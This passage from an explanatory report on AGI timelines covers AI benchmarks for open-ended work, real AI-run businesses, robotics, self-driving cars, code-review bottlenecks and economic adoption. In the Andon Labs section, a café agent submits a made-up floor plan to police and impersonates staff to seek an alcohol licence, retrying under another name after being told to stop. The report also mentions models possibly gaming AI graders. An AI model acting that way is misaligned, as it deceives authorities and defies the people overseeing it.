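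Those two figures aren't directly comparable, because people graded the first set of answers and AI graded the later ones. Wiblin thinks a human panel might rate the models' work lower, but he is confident that the models got much better, because less than a year earlier AI graders had preferred the human answers. Part of the gain could still come from models learning to produce answers that AI graders score highly. Because each task is well defined, a high score on GDPval shows that a model can do the pieces of a job after someone else has divided it up.

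In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and tries to make as much profit as it can from a simulated vending machine. In mid-2025 models typically finished with about $1,000, and a year later with about $10,000. The designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000. The best strategy is strange and involves persuading suppliers to hand over stock for almost nothing and selling only goods with very high margins, such as family-sized bags of Doritos. Models fall short because they don't work out which strategies earn the most in the game. Some recent models have also done worse because their developers trained them to behave more ethically and ruthless tactics win, so a lower score doesn't always mean worse business sense.

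The AI Village gives models real projects to do alone or in groups. The models have raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 worth of merchandise, recruited 39 people for an experiment and held an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended. Earlier models lost track of what they were doing until a person stepped in. Newer ones rarely need that much help, but they spend too much of their time planning rather than carrying out the plans.

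Andon Labs went further and put AI in charge of two real businesses, a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The agent that runs the café, called Mona, hired two baristas and manages them through Slack. It arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for permission to put seats outside, using a floor plan it had made up. It also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence and, after being told to stop, tried again under another employee's name. Some days it forgot to order food in time, and it bought 120 eggs although the café has no way of cooking them.

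In two months, a café sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries while its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Luna, a Claude-based agent that runs a shop, handles daily operations fairly well but does almost no long-term strategic planning. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of San Francisco rents.

These losses are weak evidence that AI manages worse than people. No human manager ran the same café with the same money, and Wiblin believes that most new cafés close within a few years. The invented floor plan and the impersonations are stronger evidence, because they had nothing to do with competition or rent. Still, both businesses opened and served customers.

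AA-Briefcase, which was new in July, sets models a month's worth of work in fields such as product management and industry strategy. The models must search thousands of disorganised files and balance people's conflicting demands. Fable had the best results, but it completed every part of a task only about 3% of the time.

When a score counts only work that meets every requirement, steady progress can look like failure followed by a sudden breakthrough. A model that meets each of 20 independent requirements 84% of the time would meet all 20 only 3% of the time (0.84^20). Raising the rate for each requirement to 95% would lift the overall score to 36%. The 3% result therefore shows that models can't yet be left to do such a month-long task unsupervised, but it doesn't measure how much they still need to improve.

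### A delay or a lasting gap

Several results are consistent with the view that AI models are improving at open-ended work as they did at verifiable work, but later. Among the models in METR's March 2025 paper, success rose at about the same pace on messier tasks as on cleaner ones. Models also did far better at Vending-Bench 2 in mid-2026 than a year earlier. Wiblin describes the change on messy tasks as going from "catastrophic failure to mere failure", and says the models' written reasoning and plans are clearly better. If this continues, the weak results in the café and the AI Village would resemble those of early coding agents, which people found too unreliable to use until late 2025.

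Wiblin suspects that progress on messy work is slower, because training on it is so much harder. Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing every month. He thinks benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because they must be scored mechanically, and so leave out the messiness of real jobs, even in computer science. His evidence is mainly about horizons at 80% success. At 50% success, with horizons doubling about every 5 months on OpenAI's research tasks and every 3.6 months on METR's, the ratio between the two would still double roughly every 13 months. But many of OpenAI's tasks are verifiable, so this compares benchmarks with real work more than verifiable work with open-ended work.

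The evidence is strong that AI is improving at least somewhat at open-ended work. It is much weaker evidence that skills learned on verifiable tasks carry over to open-ended ones, because companies don't train only on verifiable tasks. They also build practice environments for office work, as Dwarkesh Patel has described, and reward models according to human or AI judgement. If most of the gains came from direct practice, AI might need separate training for each new kind of job, and unusual jobs with few records would remain difficult. AI would get better at those jobs too if most of the gains came from carry-over.

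A developer could distinguish between the two explanations by taking two copies of a model, giving only one of them more training on verifiable tasks, and comparing both on open-ended work. Outside researchers can't do this with the leading models because they don't control the training. On the public evidence, a delay is at least as plausible as a permanent barrier, but nobody can say whether the delay is constant or getting longer.

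### Why the two rates can't be compared

To compare how fast AI is improving at different kinds of work, researchers need a scale on which every step represents the same gain in ability, as every degree represents the same difference in temperature. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no such scale exists for AI. A higher benchmark score usually indicates a better model, but the difference in points doesn't measure how much better it is. Wiblin makes the same complaint about comparing progress on messy and clean tasks, and considers that comparison one of the most important open questions for forecasting AI's effects.

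An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose success on a set of verifiable tasks rises from 50% to 90% in one year, while success on a set of open-ended tasks rises from 5% to 35%.

| Measure of progress | Verifiable tasks | Open-ended tasks | Faster improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 40 | 30 | Verifiable |
| Growth in the success rate | 1.8-fold | 7-fold | Open-ended |
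| Fall in the failure rate | 80% | 32% | Verifiable |

Results measured in dollars have the same problem. The typical final balance in Vending-Bench 2 grew tenfold in a year, but the profit, which excludes the $500 every model starts with, grew 19-fold. Neither figure can be compared with the growth in a time horizon, because earning twice as much is not the same achievement as finishing a task that takes a person twice as long.

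Time horizons can't easily provide the common scale either. METR has to decide whether each run succeeded, and on open-ended work that decision depends on the judge. A person may also use extra time to improve the result rather than to finish it. A consultant could write a strategy in a day or spend a month on it, so the task has no single length.

The existing tests also have practical problems. Scores are close to the maximum on GDPval and close to zero on AA-Briefcase, so real gains may hardly change either. GDPval's graders have changed, as have the AI Village's projects, models and software. Andon Labs has one café and can't reopen it under the same conditions with last year's model.

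METR's study of maintainers avoids some of these difficulties because it scores the same software problems in two ways. In its main analysis, the acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but this estimate changed a great deal when METR analysed the data differently.

| Analysis | How much more slowly acceptance rose, in points per year | Standard error |
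|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Without the adjustment for maintainers' inconsistency | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Only models that were the best at release | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Only the project Sphinx | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| Only the project scikit-learn | −12.1 (acceptance rose faster) | 10.0 |

METR calls the slower rise only suggestive. A firmer answer would need many more tasks, the same experts judging old and new models' work without knowing which is which, and a scale wide enough that several generations of models don't bunch at the top or bottom. Even then, it would cover only work that experts can judge within a few hours, and would leave out decisions whose results take months or years to appear, like those of Wiblin's chief executive.

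## Robotics and physical work

Physical work is another area where AI gets slow feedback, because each attempt takes a real robot or a good simulation of one. But robotics delays AGI only if the definition of AGI includes physical ability, or if AI's cognitive ability can't change much in the world without robots. Of the definitions compared earlier, only Hassabis's includes physical skill. Amodei's powerful AI has no body and only has to control existing equipment through a computer.

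Two well-known arguments about the difficulty of robotics concern the effects of AGI rather than its date. Ege Erdil, one of the forecasters in the 2023 conversation, asks which jobs AI will automate first. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, asks when humanoid robots will be useful. The importance of either argument depends on how AI is expected to transform the world, which Erdil discussed on an Epoch AI podcast. Robots matter less if a "country of geniuses" transforms the world through research than if the transformation requires automating everyday jobs.

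### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote, in a passage quoted in *AI as Normal Technology*, that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox. As an example, Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but matched people at outlining the cats in a photograph only in the 2010s.

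Erdil builds on Moravec's evolutionary explanation. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while the connections in a brain could hold about 100,000 gigabytes. Genes therefore can't store what an adult knows and can only specify how the brain is built and how it learns. By Erdil's estimate, a brain does the equivalent of 10^23 to 10^25 calculations in its first 30 years. Leading AI models use at least as many and learn from far more data, so where people are still better, the brain must have better methods of learning.

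Evolution should have improved those methods most for very old skills that mattered greatly for survival, such as seeing and moving. These skills look easy because nearly everyone is good at them. Erdil suggests, as a rough guide, that AI will automate a task early if outstanding people are much better at it than typical people. He expected research, programming and parts of senior management to be automated before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but their jobs need less dexterity.

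Erdil calls this picture speculative. AI's rapid progress in programming fits it, but programming also has plentiful data and automatic tests, which would explain the progress without appealing to evolution. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox, considering it more a statement of what AI technologists value than a fact, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). Even if Erdil has the order right, we can't infer from it how many years separate an automated programmer from an automated plumber.

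### How robots learn from demonstrations

Many current robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The company Physical Intelligence released one such model, π0.7, in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues started with a 4-billion-parameter model already trained on images and text, then added a smaller network that produces movements (*π0.7*).

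To make training examples, people operate robots by remote control while software records the camera images, joint positions and movements. Annotators label each segment with an instruction, such as "open the fridge door". Training then adjusts the model to predict the operator's next movements from the images, joint positions and instruction. In use, the model predicts a short series of movements, the robot carries out some or all of them, and the model predicts again from new images.

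The method resembles training a language model to predict the next piece of text, except that people have to make nearly all the robot recordings specifically for training, whereas the text already existed. For π0.5, its 2025 model, Physical Intelligence had about 400 hours of recordings from the kind of mobile robot it tested, or ten weeks of full-time work for one operator. It added data from other robots and from the web. When the company trained the model without the recordings from stationary robots in other homes, the share of instructions the robot followed fell from 86% to 66%.

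Developers can add to scarce data by using recordings they would once have thrown away. Ai and colleagues included failed attempts, robots' own earlier runs and videos of people doing chores. They labelled recordings with their speed, quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and any mistakes, so that they could later prompt the model for fast, good work. In a laundry-folding test, adding lower-quality recordings kept improving the model when they were labelled, but could make it worse when they were not.

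### Touch and dexterity

Brooks's September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* argues that most of these recordings lack the most important information, which is touch. Engineers could record and replay sound and pictures long before AI learned from them, but nobody has an equivalent for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. In a demonstration from a Swedish laboratory, a person took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it, and four times as long when her fingertips were numbed.

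Brooks thinks companies such as Tesla and Figure will not achieve human dexterity by training humanoid robots on videos of people's hands. He predicts the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had told journalists six months earlier that the problem was "a few years" from being solved, according to Scientific American. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips for robots and Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investors' money.

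Robots have since done more without a sense of touch than Brooks's essay suggests they would. He cited the "robot Olympics", 15 everyday challenges that his colleague Benjie Holson had proposed for humanoids. By December 2025, Physical Intelligence had trained a model to do several of them. Its π0.7 model can make a peanut butter sandwich, peel vegetables and turn a shirt inside out, using only cameras, joint positions and simple two-fingered grippers.

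Brooks's forecast concerns humanoids that can take over human jobs without changes to the work, so these results don't refute it. Cameras are little help for tasks such as reaching into a bag and finding the right object by feel. Holson also pointed out that folding towels suits today's robots because it needs little force and tolerates errors of one to three centimetres.

Brooks also sees a safety problem with walking humanoids, and advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized one. These robots use powerful motors to keep their balance. A small one may be fairly safe to stand beside, but a robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass.

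### Simulation, trials and reliability

Robots can practise in a simulator without breaking anything, and many copies can practise at once. But a simulator only approximates friction, soft materials and the clutter of a real room, so a skill that works there may fail on a real robot. Even a change of scene within a simulator can sharply reduce performance. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) reports results for π0.5 in clean simulated scenes and in randomly varied ones. Success at lifting a pot fell from 80% to 5%, and at adjusting a bottle from 100% to 8%. Average success across 15 short tasks fell from 49% to 17%, although success at pressing a bell and an alarm clock rose sharply.

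Real trials avoid this problem but take much longer. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a low-cost test for robot models, ran more than 800 trials of 90 seconds each on seven models. That took over 20 hours, so it tried each model only once on each variant of a task. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) gave a robot ten trials per task. The robot's average success rate was 92.5% on familiar, short tasks with one arm and 72% on tasks that needed two arms to work together.

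Ten trials can't establish high reliability. If a robot succeeds in nine of ten trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. At 90 seconds each, those trials would take one robot 75 hours, not counting the time to put everything back in place between them. The tester might have to repeat them all after any change to the model.

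### Results in unfamiliar homes and real workplaces

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot had to follow three to six instructions, for example to tidy objects or clean up a spill. π0.7 scored much higher than the company's two previous models. The score was the share of individual instructions the robot followed, which is higher than the share of jobs it completed. A robot that follows 90% of instructions would follow six in a row only 53% of the time.

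| Work | Result | Human help |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that π0.7 had practised | Success often above 90% | None during the task |
| Tasks new to π0.7, or new to the robot it controlled | Success of 60–80% | None for short tasks; spoken coaching for long ones |
| Laundry business using the earlier π0.6 | Robot worked on its own 92% of the time | A person needed for the other 8% |

The long new tasks took up to five minutes. When Ai and colleagues asked only for a cooked sweet potato, the task was too complex for the model, so a person had to talk the robot through it with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The team then trained a second model on those instructions to replace the person, and the robot did about as well. Ai and colleagues say they can't be sure which tasks were truly new, because similar actions may appear somewhere in such a large collection of recordings.

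The laundry figure comes from RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), which also reports that a warehouse robot packed 165 items an hour. At 92% autonomy, a robot needs a person for nearly five minutes of every hour. One person could in theory look after 12 robots, but only if no two ever needed help at the same time. The company that uses the packing robots told Physical Intelligence that success rates and speed had risen with each new model, but it still employs a team to step in remotely.

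A robot can therefore save labour well before it can work alone. These tests cover minutes of household chores and repetitive work at fixed stations, whereas a plumber works all day in a series of unfamiliar buildings.

### What happened with self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have a much longer record than household robots. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated a time horizon for Tesla's Full Self-Driving software from the average distance between required driver takeovers. METR converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. It then multiplied the average time between takeovers by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, because a system with a constant failure rate has a 50% chance of failing within 0.69 times its average time between failures. A car that averages 100 city miles between takeovers would have a time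 horizon of 139 minutes.

This horizon doubled about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months in software, mathematics and science questions. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes five and a half years. But METR's data came largely from drivers, who may use the software only where they trust it. METR also thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, and one company's product is weak evidence of how quickly AI will improve at physical work in general.

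Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its cars had one such crash about every 1.5 million miles, compared with one every 265,000 miles for human drivers. The human figure excludes freeways and includes an estimate of crashes not reported to the police.

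An outside study supports the main result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. The reduction in all crashes serious enough to report was 68% overall but only 35% in San Francisco. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure.

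Freeways have been much harder. Waymo had aimed to drive on them since 2009 but began public driverless rides there only in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". In May 2026 the company paused these rides because its cars had entered construction zones. It recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

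On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into another construction zone, and the next day one tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The state's regulator told CBS News that the new incidents had happened despite the corrections Waymo made after May (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

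Waymo's good crash record is compatible with these failures. The construction zone incident would not appear among injury crashes because nobody was hurt and no cars collided. A system can be safer than people in ordinary traffic and still misread rare situations that most drivers understand at once. According to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, CNN found hundreds of reports of dangerous manoeuvres by robotaxis, though Waymo called the problems largely isolated.

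Waymo took 11 years to launch a public service and 16 to extend it to freeways. This timeline probably overstates the delay for robots that fold laundry or pack boxes, because a dropped shirt does little harm and much of Waymo's early work predates today's models. It is a better guide to jobs such as surgery or lifting frail patients, where a rare mistake can kill someone.

### Whether AI could manage without better robots

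AI could get physical work done by directing people. Agents have already done this on a small scale with the two baristas in the Stockholm café. Erdil expects AI to make management much more productive, although he thinks people will keep the managers' jobs for social and legal reasons. But instructions can't give a beginner a surgeon's manual skill, and the number of workers is limited. By Amdahl's law, if planning and design take 60% of the time on a project and AI makes them instant, the project finishes 2.5 times as fast. If planning takes only 10% of the time, as it might for a plumber, the work finishes about 1.1 times as fast.

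This reply therefore works well for AI research and software, which require little physical work, and poorly for construction or care work. Slow progress in robotics is unlikely to delay the automation of AI research, except where it depends on building data centres and chip factories.

AI could also put existing machines to new uses. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began to let customers adapt its models to their own robots. Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of industrial arms, though they had no recordings of those arms doing laundry. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators who controlled the same arms remotely and had never folded shirts with them. The result suggests that a company wouldn't need to collect new recordings for every type of arm. But a machine bolted to a factory floor still couldn't do jobs elsewhere, such as fixing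 a leaking pipe.

AI could change the dates most by speeding up robotics itself. If Erdil is right that the brain's advantage lies in its methods of learning, automated researchers might find methods that need far fewer demonstrations. Better hardware would take longer. Brooks notes that nobody has yet made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. He expects years of further research before convincing laboratory demonstrations, and more years before useful products. AI could shorten the research much more than the manufacturing or physical testing, such as year-long wear tests, so robots able to do most manual jobs would probably still arrive some years after AI that can do most cognitive work.

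## From capable models to changed workplaces

A model may be able to do a task long before any firm uses it for that task, and firms may use it for years before they produce more. Suppose a model learns to assess simple insurance claims. An insurer might need a year to test it and connect it to the company's records. Even then, customers would not get their money any sooner if every claim still waited a week for a manager's signature. Most definitions of AGI concern only what a model can do, so AGI could exist for some time without much effect on company accounts or national statistics.

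### How the remaining human work limits the gain

If a job takes a person ten hours and AI does eight of them instantly, the person still needs two hours, so the job goes five times as fast. Better AI can't raise that figure unless it also takes over some of the last two hours. This is Amdahl's law again. When AI's part takes no time at all, the formula becomes:

maximum speed-up = 1 / share of the work that people still do

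| Share people still do | Speed-up if AI's part is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI's part is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 100 |

Checking AI's work can increase the human share. If the person in the example needs an extra hour for this, the job takes three hours and the speed-up falls from 5 to 3.3.

Automating the first half of a job doubles its speed, and so does cutting the share done by people from 2% to 1%. So if AI eventually takes over the parts that people still do, firms could see modest gains for years and then very large ones quickly.

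The formula also assumes that people move to the remaining work as soon as AI frees them. But in a firm, different people often handle different stages of the work. If a team's programmers write 20 changes a week instead of 10, but its reviewers can check only 10, the team still releases 10 a week until it moves people into reviewing or makes reviewing faster.

### Code review at 700 software companies

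Many software companies have run into this problem. Before a change becomes part of a product, a second programmer usually reviews it. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied how this process changed after companies adopted coding agents. They used data from Jellyfish, which sells tools for tracking engineers' work. The sample covered more than 700,000 employees at over 700 companies from 2021 to March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, a summary of Ars Technica's report on the study.

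Chen and Stratton worked out when each company began using agents, then compared changes at companies that adopted them at different times. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* identifies the method as difference-in-differences. This method removes the effect of anything that happened to the whole industry at once, but its results would be misleading if companies tended to adopt agents just when their output was about to change for other reasons.

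| Measure | Change after companies adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Changes submitted for review | +23% |
| Comments per submitted change | +35% |
| Time from submission to acceptance | +49% |
| Share of employees who review code | +14% |
| Rate of completing features and other tracked tasks | No statistically significant change |

The average wait rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Reviewers asked for corrections nearly twice as often. With 23% more changes and 35% more comments on each, they wrote or read about 66% more comments. By March 2026, 80% of the companies used AI for some reviewing, but it wrote only 23% of the comments.

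The study can't rule out a gain in finished software that was too small to detect. Its data also stop in March 2026, when many companies were still working out how to use agents. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that Chen and Stratton think much of the bottleneck could disappear if AI's code improves enough to need less checking, though they had not yet seen this in their data.

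A second large study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), did find more finished software. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Autocomplete tools, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised the number of saved changes by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. If saved changes measured coding speed correctly, developers would be coding 2.8 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, that speedup would produce 30% more releases if coding made up about 36% of the work.

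*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people won't remain the bottleneck, because agents can take over reviewing too. It cites, among other evidence, SWE-bench, where the share of real software problems AI could solve rose from under 2% to over 70% in roughly two years. But SWE-bench measures whether agents can write changes that pass automatic tests. In a METR study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed, though the newest model studied was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The human share of reviewing will probably shrink, but a company that dropped human review too early would release many faults like those the maintainers caught.

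### METR's trials with experienced developers

Counting lines of code is a poor way to measure productivity, because AI may write more of them to do the same job. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) measured time instead, in a randomised trial for METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

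The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they had expected it to reduce the time they needed by 24% and afterwards believed there had been a 20% reduction. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for results and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown. The developers expected too much of AI, and its output was often unreliable. They also knew their projects so well that help was of little use. The projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge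 about them. In small new projects or unfamiliar code, AI might have saved a lot of time.

The trial had only 16 developers, so the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The gap between what people believed and what happened is a more reliable finding, and a good reason to distrust surveys that ask programmers how much faster AI makes them. The trial also shows the risk of measuring productivity by the amount of code, because developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of expected work when they could use AI.

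METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported the results in February, from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16 developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same developers, later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

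Neither of the later estimates is clearly different from zero. METR thinks these estimates probably understate the benefit, because some developers found AI so useful that they no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more people.

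For example, a developer might have one task that takes 20 hours by hand but 2 hours with AI, and another that takes 2 hours either way. If she submits only the second, the trial records no benefit, although AI would cut her total from 22 hours to 4. One participant admitted to avoiding tasks like the first.

Agents also made it harder for developers to say how long each task had taken, because they could start an agent on one task and do something else while it worked. METR believes that AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much. METR could assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole trial, which would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even more developers might then refuse to join.

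### The argument that AI is a normal technology

If programmers, who work entirely on computers, have trouble turning faster work into more finished products, people in other industries may take much longer to do so. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building useful products from them, and getting people and organisations to use those products. Each has its own speed limit, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

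Their main historical example is electricity. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had hardly shown up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrifying their existing factories. The large gains came when they redesigned the buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them. Companies had to discover these changes by experiment.

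Narayanan and Kapoor expect further delays where mistakes have serious consequences. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It used data on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on doctors having spotted the illness first. Organisations also depend on knowledge that their staff never write down, so a product that works in one company may need months of adjustment in another.

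People can start using a chatbot without rebuilding a factory, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a tool is different from using it much. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. The study behind these figures estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875%, which amounts to a 25% gain for each hour of use. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40% of their working hours to raise productivity by 10%.

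The comparison with electricity is also weaker if AI can help workplaces adapt to it. A system that met Amodei's definition of powerful AI could plan new workflows, write the connecting software and train the staff, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. That help would save more time where the delay comes from working out what to change than where it comes from getting people to agree, because AI couldn't make a regulator approve a product or a hospital accept the legal risk.

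In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. But they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement instead of dismissing it. In their first tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents wrote.

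Kapoor and colleagues also treat bottlenecks as something people can remove. For instance, AI may soon find promising drugs much faster, while clinical trials still take years. They ask whether simulations or new rules could speed up testing without making it less safe. Their forecast of slow change therefore depends partly on whether institutions adopt reforms the researchers recommend.

### How quickly businesses have taken up AI

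The case against decades of delay rests on how much businesses already use AI and spend on it. By March 2026, 95% of the companies in the Harvard study had introduced coding agents, which hardly any company had two years earlier. METR noted in February that Claude Code alone was writing about 4% of all changes on GitHub. Thoughtworks' *Is AI governance even the right conversation?* cites the payments company Ramp's index of business spending, in which the share of businesses that use AI passed 50% in 2026. Ramp's customers may adopt new software sooner than most businesses do.

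Revenue is a better sign of adoption than the number of users, because firms rarely keep paying for a tool they don't use. By early 2026, AI companies' revenue had exceeded even the prediction in *AI 2027*. But in the first quarter of that year, according to Thoughtworks, OpenAI lost $1.22 for every dollar it earned, so customers were paying much less than the full cost of the service and the research behind it. They might use AI less if prices rose to cover that cost, although the price of a given level of performance is falling fast.

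The rising price of renting older chips, such as the Nvidia H100, is also a sign of strong demand, because it normally falls as newer chips come out. But some of the customers are AI companies running their own experiments, so the price reflects more than what ordinary businesses gain from AI.

This evidence makes it hard to argue that AI is spreading as slowly as electricity did. But it covers spending and use, and quick adoption shortens only one part of the delay between capable models and changed workplaces. In the Harvard study, nearly every company used agents without completing measurably more features.

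### US output and jobs in 2026

AI has already raised US output, but mainly through a stock market boom and the building of data centres. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimated both effects with the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. The United States imported about three-quarters of that, and imports don't count towards its GDP, so only about 0.3% of GDP was left.

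AI companies' share prices have also soared, which makes shareholders richer and leads them to spend more. Including this effect, Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates a total gain of 0.6% of GDP and a reduction in unemployment of about 0.3 percentage points. He used a single model and warns that its estimates aren't definitive.

These gains would exist even if nobody had found a profitable use for the new data centres. They don't include any increase in what workers produce with AI's help. Furman believes a small increase has begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

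The effect on jobs is also hard to see in national figures. Between May 2023 and October 2026, US companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI, or about 5,000 a month, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Goldman thinks AI is reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that data centres have raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above trend. For now, building AI may be creating more jobs than using it has removed.

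Companies' explanations for layoffs are an unreliable guide to AI's effect on jobs. When the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026, its founder, Jack Dorsey, cited recent improvements in AI. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call such explanations "AI washing", in which a company blames AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Counts of layoffs attributed to AI could also be too low, since they miss firms that use AI and quietly stop hiring. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in total employment at the software companies they studied.

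### Whether slow adoption means later AGI

Weak productivity figures are poor evidence that AGI is far away. A model could pass every test in Legg's definition, or be able to do 99% of remote jobs, while most employers were still deciding whether to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument for slow effects would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Some definitions of AGI include its effects on the world. In 2018 OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that this definition describes the state of the world rather than a system. Nobody could test in a laboratory whether an AI outperforms medical researchers, because part of the researchers' job is to run experiments on patients, and society may never let AI do that alone. Under this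 definition, slow adoption would delay AGI itself, possibly by decades.

For the other definitions, adoption matters mainly because it helps fund AI development. An AI company can use its best models in its own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt them, but it needs customers or investors to pay for its chips. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) found that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet grew from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He expected it to exceed $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, to be more than the cash their operations bring in. The companies therefore depend increasingly on loans and outside investors.

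Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the planned US data centres will require $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. That is a larger share of GDP than the country spent on building its railways or on electrification. Lenders may not keep providing such sums if customers take ten years to find profitable uses for AI. A slowdown in spending would delay more capable agents, by several years in the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues.

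## What had arrived by December 2026

Slow adoption is poor evidence about whether AGI exists, so the question is what the models can do. Anthropic's 2025 forecast is the easiest to check because it lists four properties and a date.

### Anthropic's four properties

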